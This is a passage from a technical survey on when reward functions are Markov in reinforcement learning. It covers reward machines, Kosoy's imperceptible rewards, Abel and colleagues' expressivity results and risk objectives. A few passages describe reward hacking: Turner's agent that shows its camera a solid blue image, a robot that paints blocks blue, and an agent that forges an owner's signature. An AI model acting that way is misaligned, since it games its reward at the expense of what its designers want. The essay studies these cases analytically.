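Since every reward is Markov relative to the full history, learning that a particular reward has this property gives no information about the reward. There is a similar result for behaviour. Take any deterministic policy $\pi$, however foolish, and define

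$$r(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ receives 1 at every step, for a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the highest possible. Any departure from $\pi$ lowers the return, so $\pi$ is the only optimal policy for this reward. The same construction works for a robot that drives in circles until its battery runs flat, and for an agent that forges the owner's signature every time. The claim that an agent maximises some reward on its histories therefore does not rule out any deterministic behaviour.

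The claim becomes informative once we limit what the reward can depend on. Suppose that in the permission example the reward can depend only on the form, the step number and the action. Then, when the form is signed, no reward makes proceeding strictly better after asking and stopping strictly better after forging. If the agent behaved differently in the two cases, that would show that it was either indifferent between proceeding and stopping or not simply maximising a reward of this kind.

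*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a post about what consistent choices imply, uses a different restriction: it sets all rewards before the last step to 0 and assigns values only to the final state. According to the post, this restriction is needed because any policy is optimal for some choice of earlier rewards. For example, each step can reward the agent for whatever it does, by enough to outweigh everything later. When only the final state has value, an agent that picks outcome X over outcome Y in one room, then Y over X in the next room when both are equally available, can be optimal only if X and Y have equal value.

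### Whose history?

The full history in the proof is the agent's own. A fact is hidden if it affects the reward and the agent's history does not record it. Hidden facts seem to make the claim false, since the reward now depends on something outside the state. The claim survives because $R(h,a)$ is an expected reward, and taking the expectation averages over whatever the agent cannot see. If $s$ stands for the condition of the world, including any hidden facts, then

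$$R(h,a) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\, r(s,a)$$

The left side is Markov relative to the full history. On the right side, $r(s,a)$ describes what people want, and $P(s \mid h)$ is the probability of each state of the world after a given history. Because $P(s \mid h)$ depends on the environment, the average on the left does too.

Another variant of the permission example shows how much this matters. The agent can only ask, and the owner's assistant handles the form. The owner agrees with probability 0.8, in which case the assistant always signs. If the owner refuses, the assistant sometimes signs by mistake. The agent sees the form but not the owner's decision. As before, proceeding is worth 1 with consent and −10 without it.

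| How often the assistant signs after a refusal | Probability of consent, given a signed form | Expected reward for proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| 10% of the time | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 40% of the time | 0.91 | 0 |
| Always | 0.80 | −1.2 |

The history and the owner's wishes are the same in all four rows, but proceeding is a good idea in the first two offices and a bad one in the last. If an engineer trained an agent in the first office and moved it to the last, the agent's estimate of the reward would be badly wrong. A record of $r(s,a)$ would still be correct, but the agent couldn't use it without working out the new probabilities.

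For an agent that knows its environment, the average is the right thing to maximise. Any policy that acts on the history has the same expected return whether one adds up the hidden rewards or their averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k r(s_k,a_k)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k R(h_k,a_k)\Big]$$

Such an agent doesn't need to keep the history either. It can keep its belief, the probabilities $P(s \mid h)$ for every possible $s$, and merge all histories that lead to the same belief. Hutter gives the belief as a standard example of a Markov state when the agent only partly observes an MDP. But computing the belief requires the environment's probabilities, which an agent that is still learning doesn't have.

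Bowling and colleagues deal with facts hidden from the agent by applying their five axioms to a designer's histories instead of the agent's. Their main theorem covers what they call subjective goals, where the agent can compute the reward from its own observations. In that setting, as Abel and Ho put it, whatever the agent wants has to show up in its observable experience. For objective goals, the preferences belong to a designer, who has a separate stream of observations and may see more than the agent does. If the axioms hold for the designer's histories, there is a reward that depends only on the designer's latest observation, and the designer sends it to the agent.

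In the simplest case, the designer sees the full state of the world and the agent's actions, and the reward is $r(s,a)$. The designer can also keep notes, such as whether an earlier request is still open, that don't affect how the world changes. Rewards that would otherwise depend on the past can then be written as functions of the designer's current record.

There is a small complication in how the designer passes the reward on. Bowling and colleagues have the designer apply the discount before sending it, so the agent receives

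$$r_i = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{i-1} \gamma(\bar{o}_j)\Big)\, r(\bar{o}_i)$$

where $\bar{o}_j$ is the designer's observation at step $j$. If the discount varies, this number depends on all the designer's earlier observations and not just on the latest one. A reward can therefore be Markov for the designer in its original form and stop being so on its way to the agent.

If a goal is objective, a suitable reward exists, but the agent has no more information when it decides. A designer who can phone the owner can assign the correct reward, 1 or −10, every time. The agent has only a signed form, so it still has to decide based on the average reward. If it observes its rewards, a −10 becomes part of its history, and it can then infer that the owner had refused, but only after it has proceeded.

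### Rewards on what the agent sees

Turner (2019), in *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, argues that a designer who tries to avoid hidden facts by rewarding only what the agent can see makes the problem worse. Suppose the reward is the score that a wise and moral person would give each image from the agent's camera after studying it for as long as necessary. Turner objects that even this judge lacks the information to score the image properly. A black image might mean that it is night or that something terrible has happened to the camera, and an image of people dying might be real or a skilful fake.

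A score for each image can still produce good behaviour, depending on what else the agent can do. Turner's example is a reward that rises with the number of blue pixels. An agent that can only move about and look at things will look for blue objects, but one that can control what its camera shows will do better by showing itself a solid blue image forever. Turner concludes that alignment is "a property of a reward function in an environment", not of the reward function alone.

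In a newsletter summary that he shared in the post's comments, researcher Rohin Shah gives a more practical example. Someone wants a robot to gather all the blue blocks in a room and rewards it for having blue in view. This may work well if the robot can only pick up and move blocks, but it will not work if the robot also has a brush and blue paint.

The reward for seeing blue is Markov relative to the latest image because it depends only on that image. The designer wanted to reward gathering blocks, and that reward is not Markov relative to the latest image, since the same blue image can result from gathering or from painting. A designer can always make a reward Markov by letting it depend only on the state, but the resulting reward may no longer express the goal.

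The full history would distinguish the painted room from the tidy one because it includes the robot's actions, so a reward defined on histories could give no credit for blocks the robot painted blue. It would not help if someone else had painted a few red blocks blue before the robot arrived. The robot's observations and actions might contain no trace of that, and the robot could at best average over the possibilities. Blue paint can therefore cause either problem, since the state may discard information that is in the history, or the information may never have been in the history.

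Turner's argument extends to rewards on the last few observations, as long as there are not too many, but is weaker when observations are rich. It does not apply when the agent can see the full state. If the world is then also deterministic and has finitely many states, some Markov reward makes only desirable behaviour optimal. The argument also does not apply to methods in which people judge whole sequences of observations instead of single ones. In the comments, Turner makes the stronger claim that, with a sufficiently capable planner, every reward that is a weighted sum of a camera's colour values would lead to disaster, except the one that is always zero. Turner gives no proof, and the claim seems to depend on what the planner can reach.

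Another commenter suggests defining the reward on the agent's internal model of the world, so that the agent compares predicted situations rather than predicted images. The agent would then no longer benefit directly from fooling the camera, but the designer would have to find the right concept inside the model. Turner asks whether this approach could produce an agent that maximised the amount of diamond in the world, and the commenter concedes that these ideas alone would almost certainly not be enough. If the model's boundary between diamond and other things is slightly off, an agent that searches hard for high scores may end up with things that the model wrongly classifies as diamond.

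### Rewards the agent does not see

People care about many things they never perceive. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity. If her money saves someone in Africa, she will probably never see the result. One could replace the reward she can't see with its expected value given what she knows, as in the formula above. This leaves every policy's expected return unchanged, but Kosoy shows that it distorts regret.

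Regret, a common measure of how well an agent learns, is the gap between the reward the agent gets and the reward it would have got if it had known the environment from the start. Kosoy's first example has two hypotheses about the environment. Under one, the agent should always take the first action, and under the other, always the second. Both hypotheses predict the same observations whatever the agent does, so it can never find out which is true.

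Suppose each hypothesis has probability ½, and the right action earns 1 while the wrong one earns 0. The averaged reward is then ½ for both actions at every step, so the agent has no regret when judged by that reward. But an agent that knew which hypothesis was true would earn 1 each time, so the real regret is ½ at every step. The averaged reward is Markov relative to the full history, and even relative to a single state that never changes, because averaging removes any sign that there was something to learn.

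This example is difficult because the reward depends on a fact that makes no difference to anything the agent will later observe. Kosoy compares this to caring about an undetectable deity whose condition has no effect on the world. The proposed remedy is to let rewards depend only on differences that could show up in observations. Two conditions of the world count as the same if they give the same probabilities for all future observations, whatever the agent does. An instrumental reward function assigns a value to each condition, with the same value for conditions that count as the same. It must also be continuous, and the value of a mixture of conditions must be the average of their values, weighted as in the mixture.

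Kosoy proves that every instrumental reward has a matching experiment, which consists of a course of action that is certain to end and a rule for scoring what the agent observes along the way. The expected score equals the reward at the moment the experiment begins. Conversely, any experiment of this kind defines an instrumental reward.

The experiment may be expensive or destructive. Kosoy describes an agent rewarded for making paperclips inside a closed box. It can shape scrap metal with levers and hear a few sounds. It can also open a shutter to look inside, but doing so sets the machinery moving and ruins the paperclips. The agent can learn which lever movements work by looking now and then, but to have any paperclips it must keep the shutter closed most of the time, so it usually can't see the reward it is earning.

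A reward can be imperceptible even when the agent sees the whole state. In another of Kosoy's examples, a robot sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold, but at first it doesn't know whether gold or silver is heavier, so it can't tell which bin earns the reward. The reward is a function of the state and the action, but the robot has to weigh something to find out which function. For problems of roughly this kind, with visible states and unknown transitions, Kosoy proves a regret bound for an agent that alternates between ordinary learning and reward experiments. The proof assumes no mistake is irreversible.

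Later researchers have studied a more practical version, the monitored MDP, in which the agent always receives its reward but doesn't always observe it. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the agent's starting point and a large coin at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button.

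Many exploration methods assume that anything untried is excellent until experience shows otherwise. Here the agent never corrects that assumption. It takes the small coin, observes no reward, still rates both coins as excellent, and returns to the small one because it is closer. It never pushes the button, because its estimates already include the penalty for doing so. Parisi and colleagues avoid this by deliberately sending the agent to the state-action pair it has tried least, and doing so less often as the counts grow. They prove that the agent eventually finds the best policy.

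An earlier proof that a version of Q-learning converges in this setting required that the agent be able to observe every reward in at least some circumstances, and that the monitor never show a false one. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) drops the first requirement and defines the goal as the best worst-case result when some rewards stay unobservable. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) proposes a reward model that can generalise from observed cases to others, whereas earlier agents had to observe the reward for each state and action separately. In all of this work, the reward is Markov relative to a state the agent can see, but it is still hard to learn.

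Kosoy also considers rewards that depend on the observed history as well as the current state of the world. These are more flexible, but the agent can estimate them by experiment only if it remembers everything it has observed. If it forgets, it may never be able to estimate them again. They also bring back the earlier problem of ruling nothing out, because every policy is optimal for some reward of this kind. Kosoy therefore sees some value in studying the narrower class of rewards that depend only on the state of the world.

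The narrower class also cannot express some preferences about what happens after an agent is destroyed. Suppose a bodyguard robot can save someone only by blocking a bullet, which will destroy it. Afterwards it observes nothing, whether the person lives or dies. If its reward can depend only on differences that could show up in its observations, it must value the two outcomes equally, so it has no reason to care whether its sacrifice works. Kosoy notes that the reward could depend directly on the person's survival, but the agent would then no longer be guaranteed to be able to learn what the reward is. Kosoy also suggests, without working it out, relying on an outside adviser who knows which sacrifices are worthwhile.

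## How much memory a goal needs before its reward is Markov

Every reward is Markov if the state contains the full history, and some rewards are Markov even if the state is only the latest observation. Most goals need some memory, meaning whatever the state records besides the latest observation, but not the full history. For many of these goals, we can work out exactly how much memory the state needs.

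### Moving in one direction

Suppose a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, but any direction will do. The acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give this as a task that no reward on the robot's position can express. If a reward makes both always left and always right optimal from every starting cell, then left and right are both optimal moves in every cell. A policy that moves right in one cell and left in the cell to its right is therefore also optimal, even though the robot can then spend the whole run going back and forth between the two.

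In a shorter account with the same title, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) describe a robot that has to go all the way round an obstacle, in either direction. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, which its position doesn't show.

The reward becomes Markov if the state on the grid also records the direction of the last move. The reward can then be 0 for moving the same way again and −1 for changing direction. This memory needs five values, one for each of the four directions and one for "has not moved yet".

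### Two states and two actions

The smallest example that Abel and colleagues give has two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. The agent starts in $s_0$, and its task is to choose a different action in each state. We write $V_{12}$ for the value, starting from $s_0$, of the policy that chooses $a_1$ in $s_0$ and $a_2$ in $s_1$, and define $V_{11}$, $V_{21}$ and $V_{22}$ the same way. The designer wants $V_{12}$ and $V_{21}$ to be higher than $V_{11}$ and $V_{22}$.

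Both actions in $s_0$ lead to $s_1$. If both actions in $s_1$ lead back to $s_0$, the agent alternates between the states forever, and each policy's value is

$$V_{ij} = \frac{r(s_0,a_i) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_j)}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Adding the values in pairs gives

$$V_{12} + V_{21} = V_{11} + V_{22}$$

because each side contains all four rewards exactly once. If the two mixed policies both had higher values than the two others, the left side would be larger than the right. So no reward on the state and action can express the task.

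According to Abel and colleagues, changing the transitions or the discount factor doesn't help either. The reason is that if a policy is not the best, changing its action in some single state gives a policy at least as good. Changing a mixed policy in one state always gives an unmixed one, so the worse mixed policy cannot beat both unmixed ones. If the mixed policies tie for best, at least one unmixed policy ties with them.

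Now let the state in $s_1$ include one more bit, which records the action the agent has just taken in $s_0$. The reward is 1 for taking the other action in $s_1$, and 0 for everything else. The mixed policies then earn 1 at every second step. With $\gamma = 0.9$,

$$V_{12} = V_{21} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac{0.9}{0.19} \approx 4.74, \qquad V_{11} = V_{22} = 0$$

One bit of memory is enough, but it also enlarges the set of policies. The agent can now act differently in $s_1$ depending on the bit, so there are eight deterministic policies instead of four. There are also new random policies, such as tossing a coin each time the agent is in $s_0$ and then taking the other action in $s_1$. This policy also earns 4.74, although it is neither of the policies the designer had in mind. With the smaller state, no policy could coordinate its switching between those two, so the designer never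 had to decide whether switching was acceptable. A designer who wants the agent to stick to its first choice needs a state that keeps that choice for the whole run.

### Checking whether a state is large enough

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that determines whether any reward on a given state expresses a given task. It relies on the fact that a policy's value is linear in the rewards:

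$$V^\pi = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

Here $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. All acceptable policies must tie and beat the others by at least $\varepsilon$. These conditions are linear in the unknown rewards, so a standard optimisation method can find the largest possible $\varepsilon$. If this maximum is 0, no reward works.

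The algorithm compares the acceptable policies only with those that differ from one of them in a single state. This is enough because any unacceptable policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal and therefore acceptable. These improvements must pass through a policy the algorithm has checked, so the original policy cannot be better than that one. A later summary, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2022), suggests using the algorithm to detect when a state representation is insufficient for a task.

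To estimate how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on 200 random tasks per setting, in small random environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the fraction that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

When every policy visits every state, a Markov reward can make two deterministic policies the only optimal ones if and only if they differ in exactly one state. With four states and three actions, there are $3^4 = 81$ deterministic policies, and each differs from 8 of the other 80 in exactly one state. A suitable reward therefore exists for only 10% of pairs. But people don't choose tasks by drawing policies at random, so neither this count nor the experiment shows how often an engineer will run into the problem. In a follow-up, *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov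 Agent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied how to convey a non-Markov reward to a standard agent.

### The smallest updatable state

An obvious candidate for the smallest sufficient state is a label that lists the expected reward $R(h,a)$ of every action $a$ after history $h$. The reward is always Markov relative to this label, and no coarser representation has that property, because merging two labels would merge histories with different expected rewards.

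However, the label is nearly useless for acting. Suppose a robot earns 1 the first time it enters room B after visiting room A. Three steps away from B, no single action earns anything, so the label is a list of zeros whether or not the robot has been in A. At the door of B, the label should show a reward of 1 for entering if the robot has been in A, and 0 if it hasn't. The old label, the action and the new observation don't determine which value is correct, so the label is not updatable. A robot that saw only this label would not know whether to walk towards A or B.

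The state therefore has to preserve differences in later rewards as well. A continuation is a sequence of further actions and observations, possibly empty. Write $h \cdot w$ for the history $h$ followed by the continuation $w$, and call two histories equivalent if no continuation ever separates their rewards:

$$h \sim h' \iff R(h \cdot w, a) = R(h' \cdot w, a) \quad \text{for every continuation } w \text{ and action } a$$

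Let $\phi^*$ merge exactly the equivalent histories. It has the properties the designer wants:

- The reward is Markov relative to $\phi^*$. Taking $w$ to be empty shows that merged histories have the same expected reward for every action.
- $\phi^*$ is updatable. If $h \sim h'$ and the same action and observation follow both, the longer histories are still equivalent, because anything that could separate them later would also have separated $h$ from $h'$.
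- No updatable representation with a Markov reward is coarser. If such a representation merges $h$ and $h'$, it also merges $h \cdot w$ and $h' \cdot w$ for every $w$, since it computes the later states from the same inputs. Those histories then have the same expected rewards, so $h \sim h'$, and $\phi^*$ merges them too.

This is the reward version of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which gives the size of the smallest automaton that recognises a given set of strings. It concerns only the reward, and the state may need to hold more information for the transitions to be Markov as well. But if the latest observation already has Markov transitions, as a robot's position on a grid usually does, the pair of observation and $\phi^*$ can serve as the state. The next observation then depends only on the current one and the action, and the update rule gives the next value of $\phi^*$. To count the values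 the memory needs, one compares histories that end with the same observation.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) gives another way to construct such a memory. The designer writes the reward as formulas about the order of events. One example gives a reward of 5.2 the first time that $p$ holds, and 7.3 at every step from the first time that $q$ holds. After each step, a procedure called progression rewrites the formulas to describe what would be rewarded from then on. In the example, progression has to distinguish four cases, because each of $p$ and $q$ may or may not have held already.

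*Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) uses a more expressive language for such formulas and constructs the smallest equivalent MDP. It also explains that an agent may receive no reward until a whole sequence satisfies the formula, so the reward comes as a surprise.

### Three goals

The goal of entering B after A requires three memory values: "not yet in A", "in A, but not in B since", and "reward already earned". Walking straight to B earns 1 under the second value and 0 under the other two, so the second must be kept separate from them. Walking to A and then to B earns 1 if the robot hasn't been in A and 0 if it has already earned its reward, so those two values must also be kept separate. If the run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, the third value is unnecessary.

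Now suppose the robot should not enter any room twice. All the rooms open onto one corridor, and the robot gets −1 each time it re-enters a room. The memory has to contain the exact set of rooms the robot has entered, because any two different sets disagree about some room, and entering that room next gives −1 in one case and 0 in the other. With $n$ rooms there are $2^n$ possible sets, or 1,048,576 for 20 rooms.

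The number of possible sets depends on the layout. If the 20 rooms are in a row, each opening only onto its neighbours, and the robot starts in the first, the rooms it has been in are always the first few, so there are only 20 possible sets. The form of the memory matters too. Twenty bits, one for each room, can represent any of the million sets. An algorithm that learns a separate value for every state will struggle with a million states, but one that takes the 20 bits as inputs and generalises may do much better.

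In the last example, the robot may press a button to end the run, and earns 1 if it has visited A and B equally often. It must remember the number of visits to A minus the number of visits to B. If this difference is 3 in one history and 5 in another, visiting B three more times and then pressing the button earns 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The same argument applies to any two different values of the difference, so no finite number of memory values is enough for runs of unlimited length. If a run allows at most 100 visits, the difference lies between −100 and 100, so 201 values are enough.

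### Reward machines

If a goal needs only finitely many memory values, a designer can write the memory down as a reward machine. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define this as a finite-state machine that changes state in response to events and determines the rewards. Their running example is a robot in an office that should deliver coffee without stepping on any decorations. The machine has two states, apart from the end of the run:

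| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Robot reaches the coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Robot steps on a decoration | End of run | 0 |
| Has coffee | Robot reaches the office | End of run | 1 |
| Has coffee | Robot steps on a decoration | End of run | 0 |
| Either | None of these | Unchanged | 0 |

A separate labelling function links the machine to the environment. It takes the old position, the action and the new position, and returns the events that have just happened. The designer has to supply both the events and the labelling function, and so decides much of what matters before learning starts.

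The product construction combines the two. If $s$ is the environment's state and $u$ the machine's, the new state is the pair $(s,u)$, and one step goes as follows:

1. The agent, in state $(s,u)$, takes an action $a$.
2. The environment moves to $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$.
3. The labelling function $L$ returns the events $L(s,a,s')$.
4. The machine moves to $u' = \delta(u, L(s,a,s'))$, where $\delta$ is its table of moves, and the agent receives the reward in the same row of the table.
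5. The new state is $(s',u')$.

The probabilities of the new pairs are therefore

$$p'\big((s',u') \mid (s,u),a\big) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta(u, L(s,a,s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The right side refers to nothing earlier than the current pair and the action, so the transitions and the reward are both Markov. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that the rewards may be non-Markovian relative to the environment's states but are Markovian relative to the pairs. On a grid of 100 cells, the coffee task has 200 pairs in which the run is still going.

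They also describe which rewards a machine can produce. Every Markov reward needs just one machine state. A reward that depends on the past needs more. A machine for it exists if the reward distinguishes only finitely many kinds of history and a regular expression can describe each kind. A regular expression is a pattern built from sequence, choice and repetition. A machine cannot count without limit, which agrees with the example of equal visits to A and B.

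*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that different machines can encode the same reward if they disagree only on sequences of events that the environment never produces, so a designer may have several to choose from. This freedom reduced a million sets of rooms to 20. But a machine that omits impossible sequences can give the wrong rewards if someone later changes the environment, for example by adding a door between the first room and the last.

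### Learning the machine

Designers can build the extra memory by hand, which De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues call "careful engineering of an extended state space" in *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*. An algorithm can also learn the memory from rewards or human judgements. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, look for the smallest machine that fits the rewards an agent has received. Their agent works in a mine, where it must find equipment, then ore, and then bring the ore to a market while avoiding traps. Platinum earns a reward of about 1.1 and gold about 1, but the reward varies with purity and market prices.

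Earlier methods assumed noise-free rewards. If two identical deliveries earned rewards of 0.95 and 1.02, such a method would have to attribute the difference to something in the past, and would either find no machine or produce one with far too many states. Corazza and colleagues instead attach a probability distribution to each reward. They prove that two machines lead to the same best policy if their expected rewards always agree. The machine needs separate states for carrying gold and carrying platinum because their average rewards differ. If the averages were equal, one state could cover both, even if the price of gold varied much more than that of platinum.

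Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, go further and learn the events themselves, without a list from the designer.

All of these methods depend on what the data contains. In *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Murjani and Patel (2026) consider a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after every late delivery on it. In one model of the route, lateness persists into the next period, and in another it does not. The planner never sends a shipment when the models' predictions differ, so both fit the records equally well. Murjani and Patel prove that no amount of data collected in this way changes the odds between two such models, and this can happen even if the data covers every state of the memory. A single shipment sent just after a late delivery would test the difference, and they give an algorithm that finds such missing experiments.

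### Counters and stacks

A machine with a counter can count without limit. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) describes a grid in which the agent can see the letter A a random number of times, $N$, before a B takes its place. The agent must then see B once and C exactly $N$ times. The machine for this task has two states and one counter. It adds 1 for each A, changes state at B, and subtracts 1 for each C. When the counter reaches 0, the agent earns a reward of 1 and the run ends.

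An ordinary reward machine can do the same job only up to a fixed limit. To handle any $N$ up to 100, it needs about 200 states, one for each number of As so far and one for each number of Cs still to come. The version with a counter is much shorter to write down, but the agent faces roughly as many different situations as before, because the value of the counter is part of the state:

$$(s, u, c)$$

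Bester and colleagues limit the length of a run, which also limits $c$. Without that limit, a machine with two counters can carry out any computation, so it can distinguish any histories that a program could.

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to a reward machine. A stack is a list in which one can add or remove items only at the top. In one of the paper's examples, an agent must find treasure in a maze and return by exactly the route it took. On the way out, the machine puts each move on the stack. On the way back, each move must be the reverse of the one at the top, which the machine then removes.

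This goal needs a lot of memory, since any two different routes require different moves on the way back. With four directions there are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible sequences of ten moves, the same as the number of subsets of 20 rooms. But the agent needs to see only the top of the stack to choose its next move on the way back. There are five cases, because the top is one of four moves or the stack is empty.

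Both can be true because the Markov property has two parts, one about rewards and one about transitions. In these machines, the reward depends only on what happens in the environment, the machine's state and the top item of the stack, so it is Markov relative to a state that shows just these things. The transitions are not, because once the top item is gone, the next one depends on the rest of the stack. The machine has to keep the whole route to compute the rewards and update the stack, but the policy can do without it. According to Varricchione and colleagues, an agent loses nothing by seeing only the top $k$ items if any two situations that differ only further down the stack have the same optimal value and the same best actions. One can check this condition directly if runs have a maximum length.

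The size of the smallest updatable state is therefore the amount of memory needed to keep track of a reward. An agent that relies on another system to do this can sometimes act perfectly well with much less.

### Risk

Some goals about risk become ordinary rewards once the state has enough memory. Suppose a person values a total return of $G$ at $\sqrt{G}$, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before. The agent can take a sure 5 or a gamble that pays 11 or 0 with equal probability. If it has earned nothing so far, the sure 5 is better, with a value of 2.24 against 1.66. If it has already earned 100, the gamble is slightly better:

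$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{111} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{100} \approx 10.27 \quad > \quad \sqrt{105} \approx 10.25$$

The best choice depends on what the agent has earned so far, which the state may not show. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2023) consider two rewards on the same states and actions, with a discount factor of at least 0.5. They prove that if both rewards rank all conceivable endless runs in the same order, their returns differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. So no second reward on those states can have a return equal to the square root of the first one's return, or to any other curved function of it.

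They mention an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state, so the state determines the whole history. In other environments, if there is no discounting, the designer can add the running total $Z$ to the state and use the telescoping construction, with a reward of $\sqrt{Z + r} - \sqrt{Z}$ at each step.

A penalty on variance is different. Suppose the score of a policy is its average return minus four times the variance of its return:

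$$\mathbb{E}[G] - 4\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$$

A sure return of 1 scores 1, and a sure return of 2 scores 2. An even lottery between them has mean 1.5 and variance 0.25, so it scores 0.5, which is worse than either outcome. Expected reward cannot represent this preference, even with the full history as the state, because the expected value of an even lottery lies halfway between the values of its outcomes. The preference violates Bowling and colleagues' independence axiom.

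Skalse and Abate discuss agents that have several rewards and aim to maximize the smallest expected return. If one policy earns returns of 1 and 0, and another earns 0 and 1, both score 0. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives an expected value of 0.5 for each return, so it scores higher than either policy alone. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward on the same states can reproduce a goal that combines several rewards only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of them.

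Memory can still help an agent pursue a goal that no reward expresses. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) studies objectives based on a psychological theory of risk in which people compare outcomes with a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains, and give too much weight to rare events. For these objectives, the best policy may have to choose at random, and the usual equation relating a state's value to the values of its successors no longer holds.

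Even so, Lepel and Barakat prove that when the number of steps is limited and each reward is a fixed function of the state and action, the agent needs only the current state, the time and the total reward so far, instead of its full history. This applies to any objective that depends only on the probabilities of the possible totals, including the variance penalty. For such a goal, the state can contain everything the agent needs to make decisions even though no Markov reward on that state expresses the goal.

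### The best policy and the whole ordering

Whether a reward expresses a goal also depends on whether it must rank all policies correctly or only identify the best one. Suppose the only options are a sure 1, a sure 2 and a lottery between them. The ordinary expected return and the variance-penalised score both rank the sure 2 first, but the expected return ranks the lottery second and the penalised score ranks it last. If training never finds the policy that earns the sure 2, an agent that maximises expected return will choose the lottery over the sure 1, which is the wrong choice under the penalised score.

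Skalse and Abate use this kind of case to argue for the stricter standard, that a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies correctly. Matching only the best policy is almost too easy, because any deterministic policy on the state is optimal for some reward on the state, and the same holds for histories. In complex environments, training rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect policies affects which one an engineer ends up with. Skalse and Abate's negative results depend partly on this standard, and an engineer who expects to get very close to the optimum may reasonably care less about them.

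Abel and colleagues use standards between these two. In the two-state example, suppose every policy is acceptable except the one that always takes $a_2$. No reward makes exactly the three acceptable policies optimal, because if $V_{12} = V_{21} = V_{11}$, then $V_{22}$ has the same value too. But if the acceptable policies only have to be better than the unacceptable one, a reward of 1 for $a_1$ and 0 for $a_2$ is enough. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the agent alternating between the states, the values are 10, 5.26 and 4.74 for the acceptable policies, and 0 for the other. For the task of choosing each action in exactly one state, no reward meets even this looser standard, because the values would violate the equation for the sums.

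### What is possible and what never happens

"You should always be able to return to the start state" is an instruction about what the agent could do. The agent may obey it without ever going back. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, and represent them by a reward that also depends on the environment's transition function $\tau$:

$$R(s, a, \tau)$$

For example, the agent might get 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which it can't get back to the start. In a known environment, the designer can work out which states those are and write an ordinary reward with the same effect. Skalse and Abate prove that this is always possible for a single environment, but that no one ordinary reward works in every environment unless the task does not really depend on $\tau$. They consider the solution for known environments unsatisfactory, because much of the point of reinforcement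 learning is to specify a task without knowing the environment in detail.

More memory doesn't help when a goal depends on something the agent hasn't observed. A robot about to go through a door may have exactly the same history in two buildings, although the door locks behind it in only one of them. Its history then doesn't determine whether it can get back, so a reward defined on histories can at best average over the possible buildings. If the robot could see from outside that the door had no handle on the inside, its history would contain that information, and the reward could depend on it.

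People may also care about what an agent would do in situations that never arise. Abel and colleagues give an example in which the desired policy takes $a_2$ in $s_0$ and $a_1$ in $s_1$, but the agent never reaches $s_1$. No reward can make this policy better than one that takes $a_2$ in both states, because the two produce the same histories and therefore the same return.

In the permission example, for instance, an owner may want an agent that always asks, and that would also stop if it ever found it had forged a signature. Two agents that always ask will earn the same return, even if one would stop after a forgery and the other would proceed. To make the return depend on this difference, the designer has to make the situation occur, such as by forcing the agent's first action to be the forgery in some training runs.

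## Which facts learned states keep and which they drop

A designer who knows the goal can work out what memory it requires and build that memory into $\phi$ by hand. In most current systems, $\phi$ is instead a neural network, which training adjusts to reduce some measure of error. The network turns the history into a list of numbers, called a learned state, and the agent acts on it. The error measure largely determines which rewards are Markov relative to the learned state.

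Many methods train the state to predict some target $Y$, such as the next camera image. Suppose training succeeds perfectly, so that the state predicts the target as well as the full history would:

$$P(Y \mid h,a) = P(Y \mid \phi(h),a)$$

If a learned state predicts $Y$ perfectly, all the histories it merges give the same probabilities for $Y$. The reward must therefore be Markov relative to that state if histories that give the same probabilities for $Y$ also give the same expected reward. If two histories give the same probabilities for $Y$ but different expected rewards, the reward may not be Markov, because a state that merges only those two still predicts $Y$ perfectly. A network with spare capacity may still distinguish them, but its training doesn't require it to.

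### Predicting observations, rewards and states

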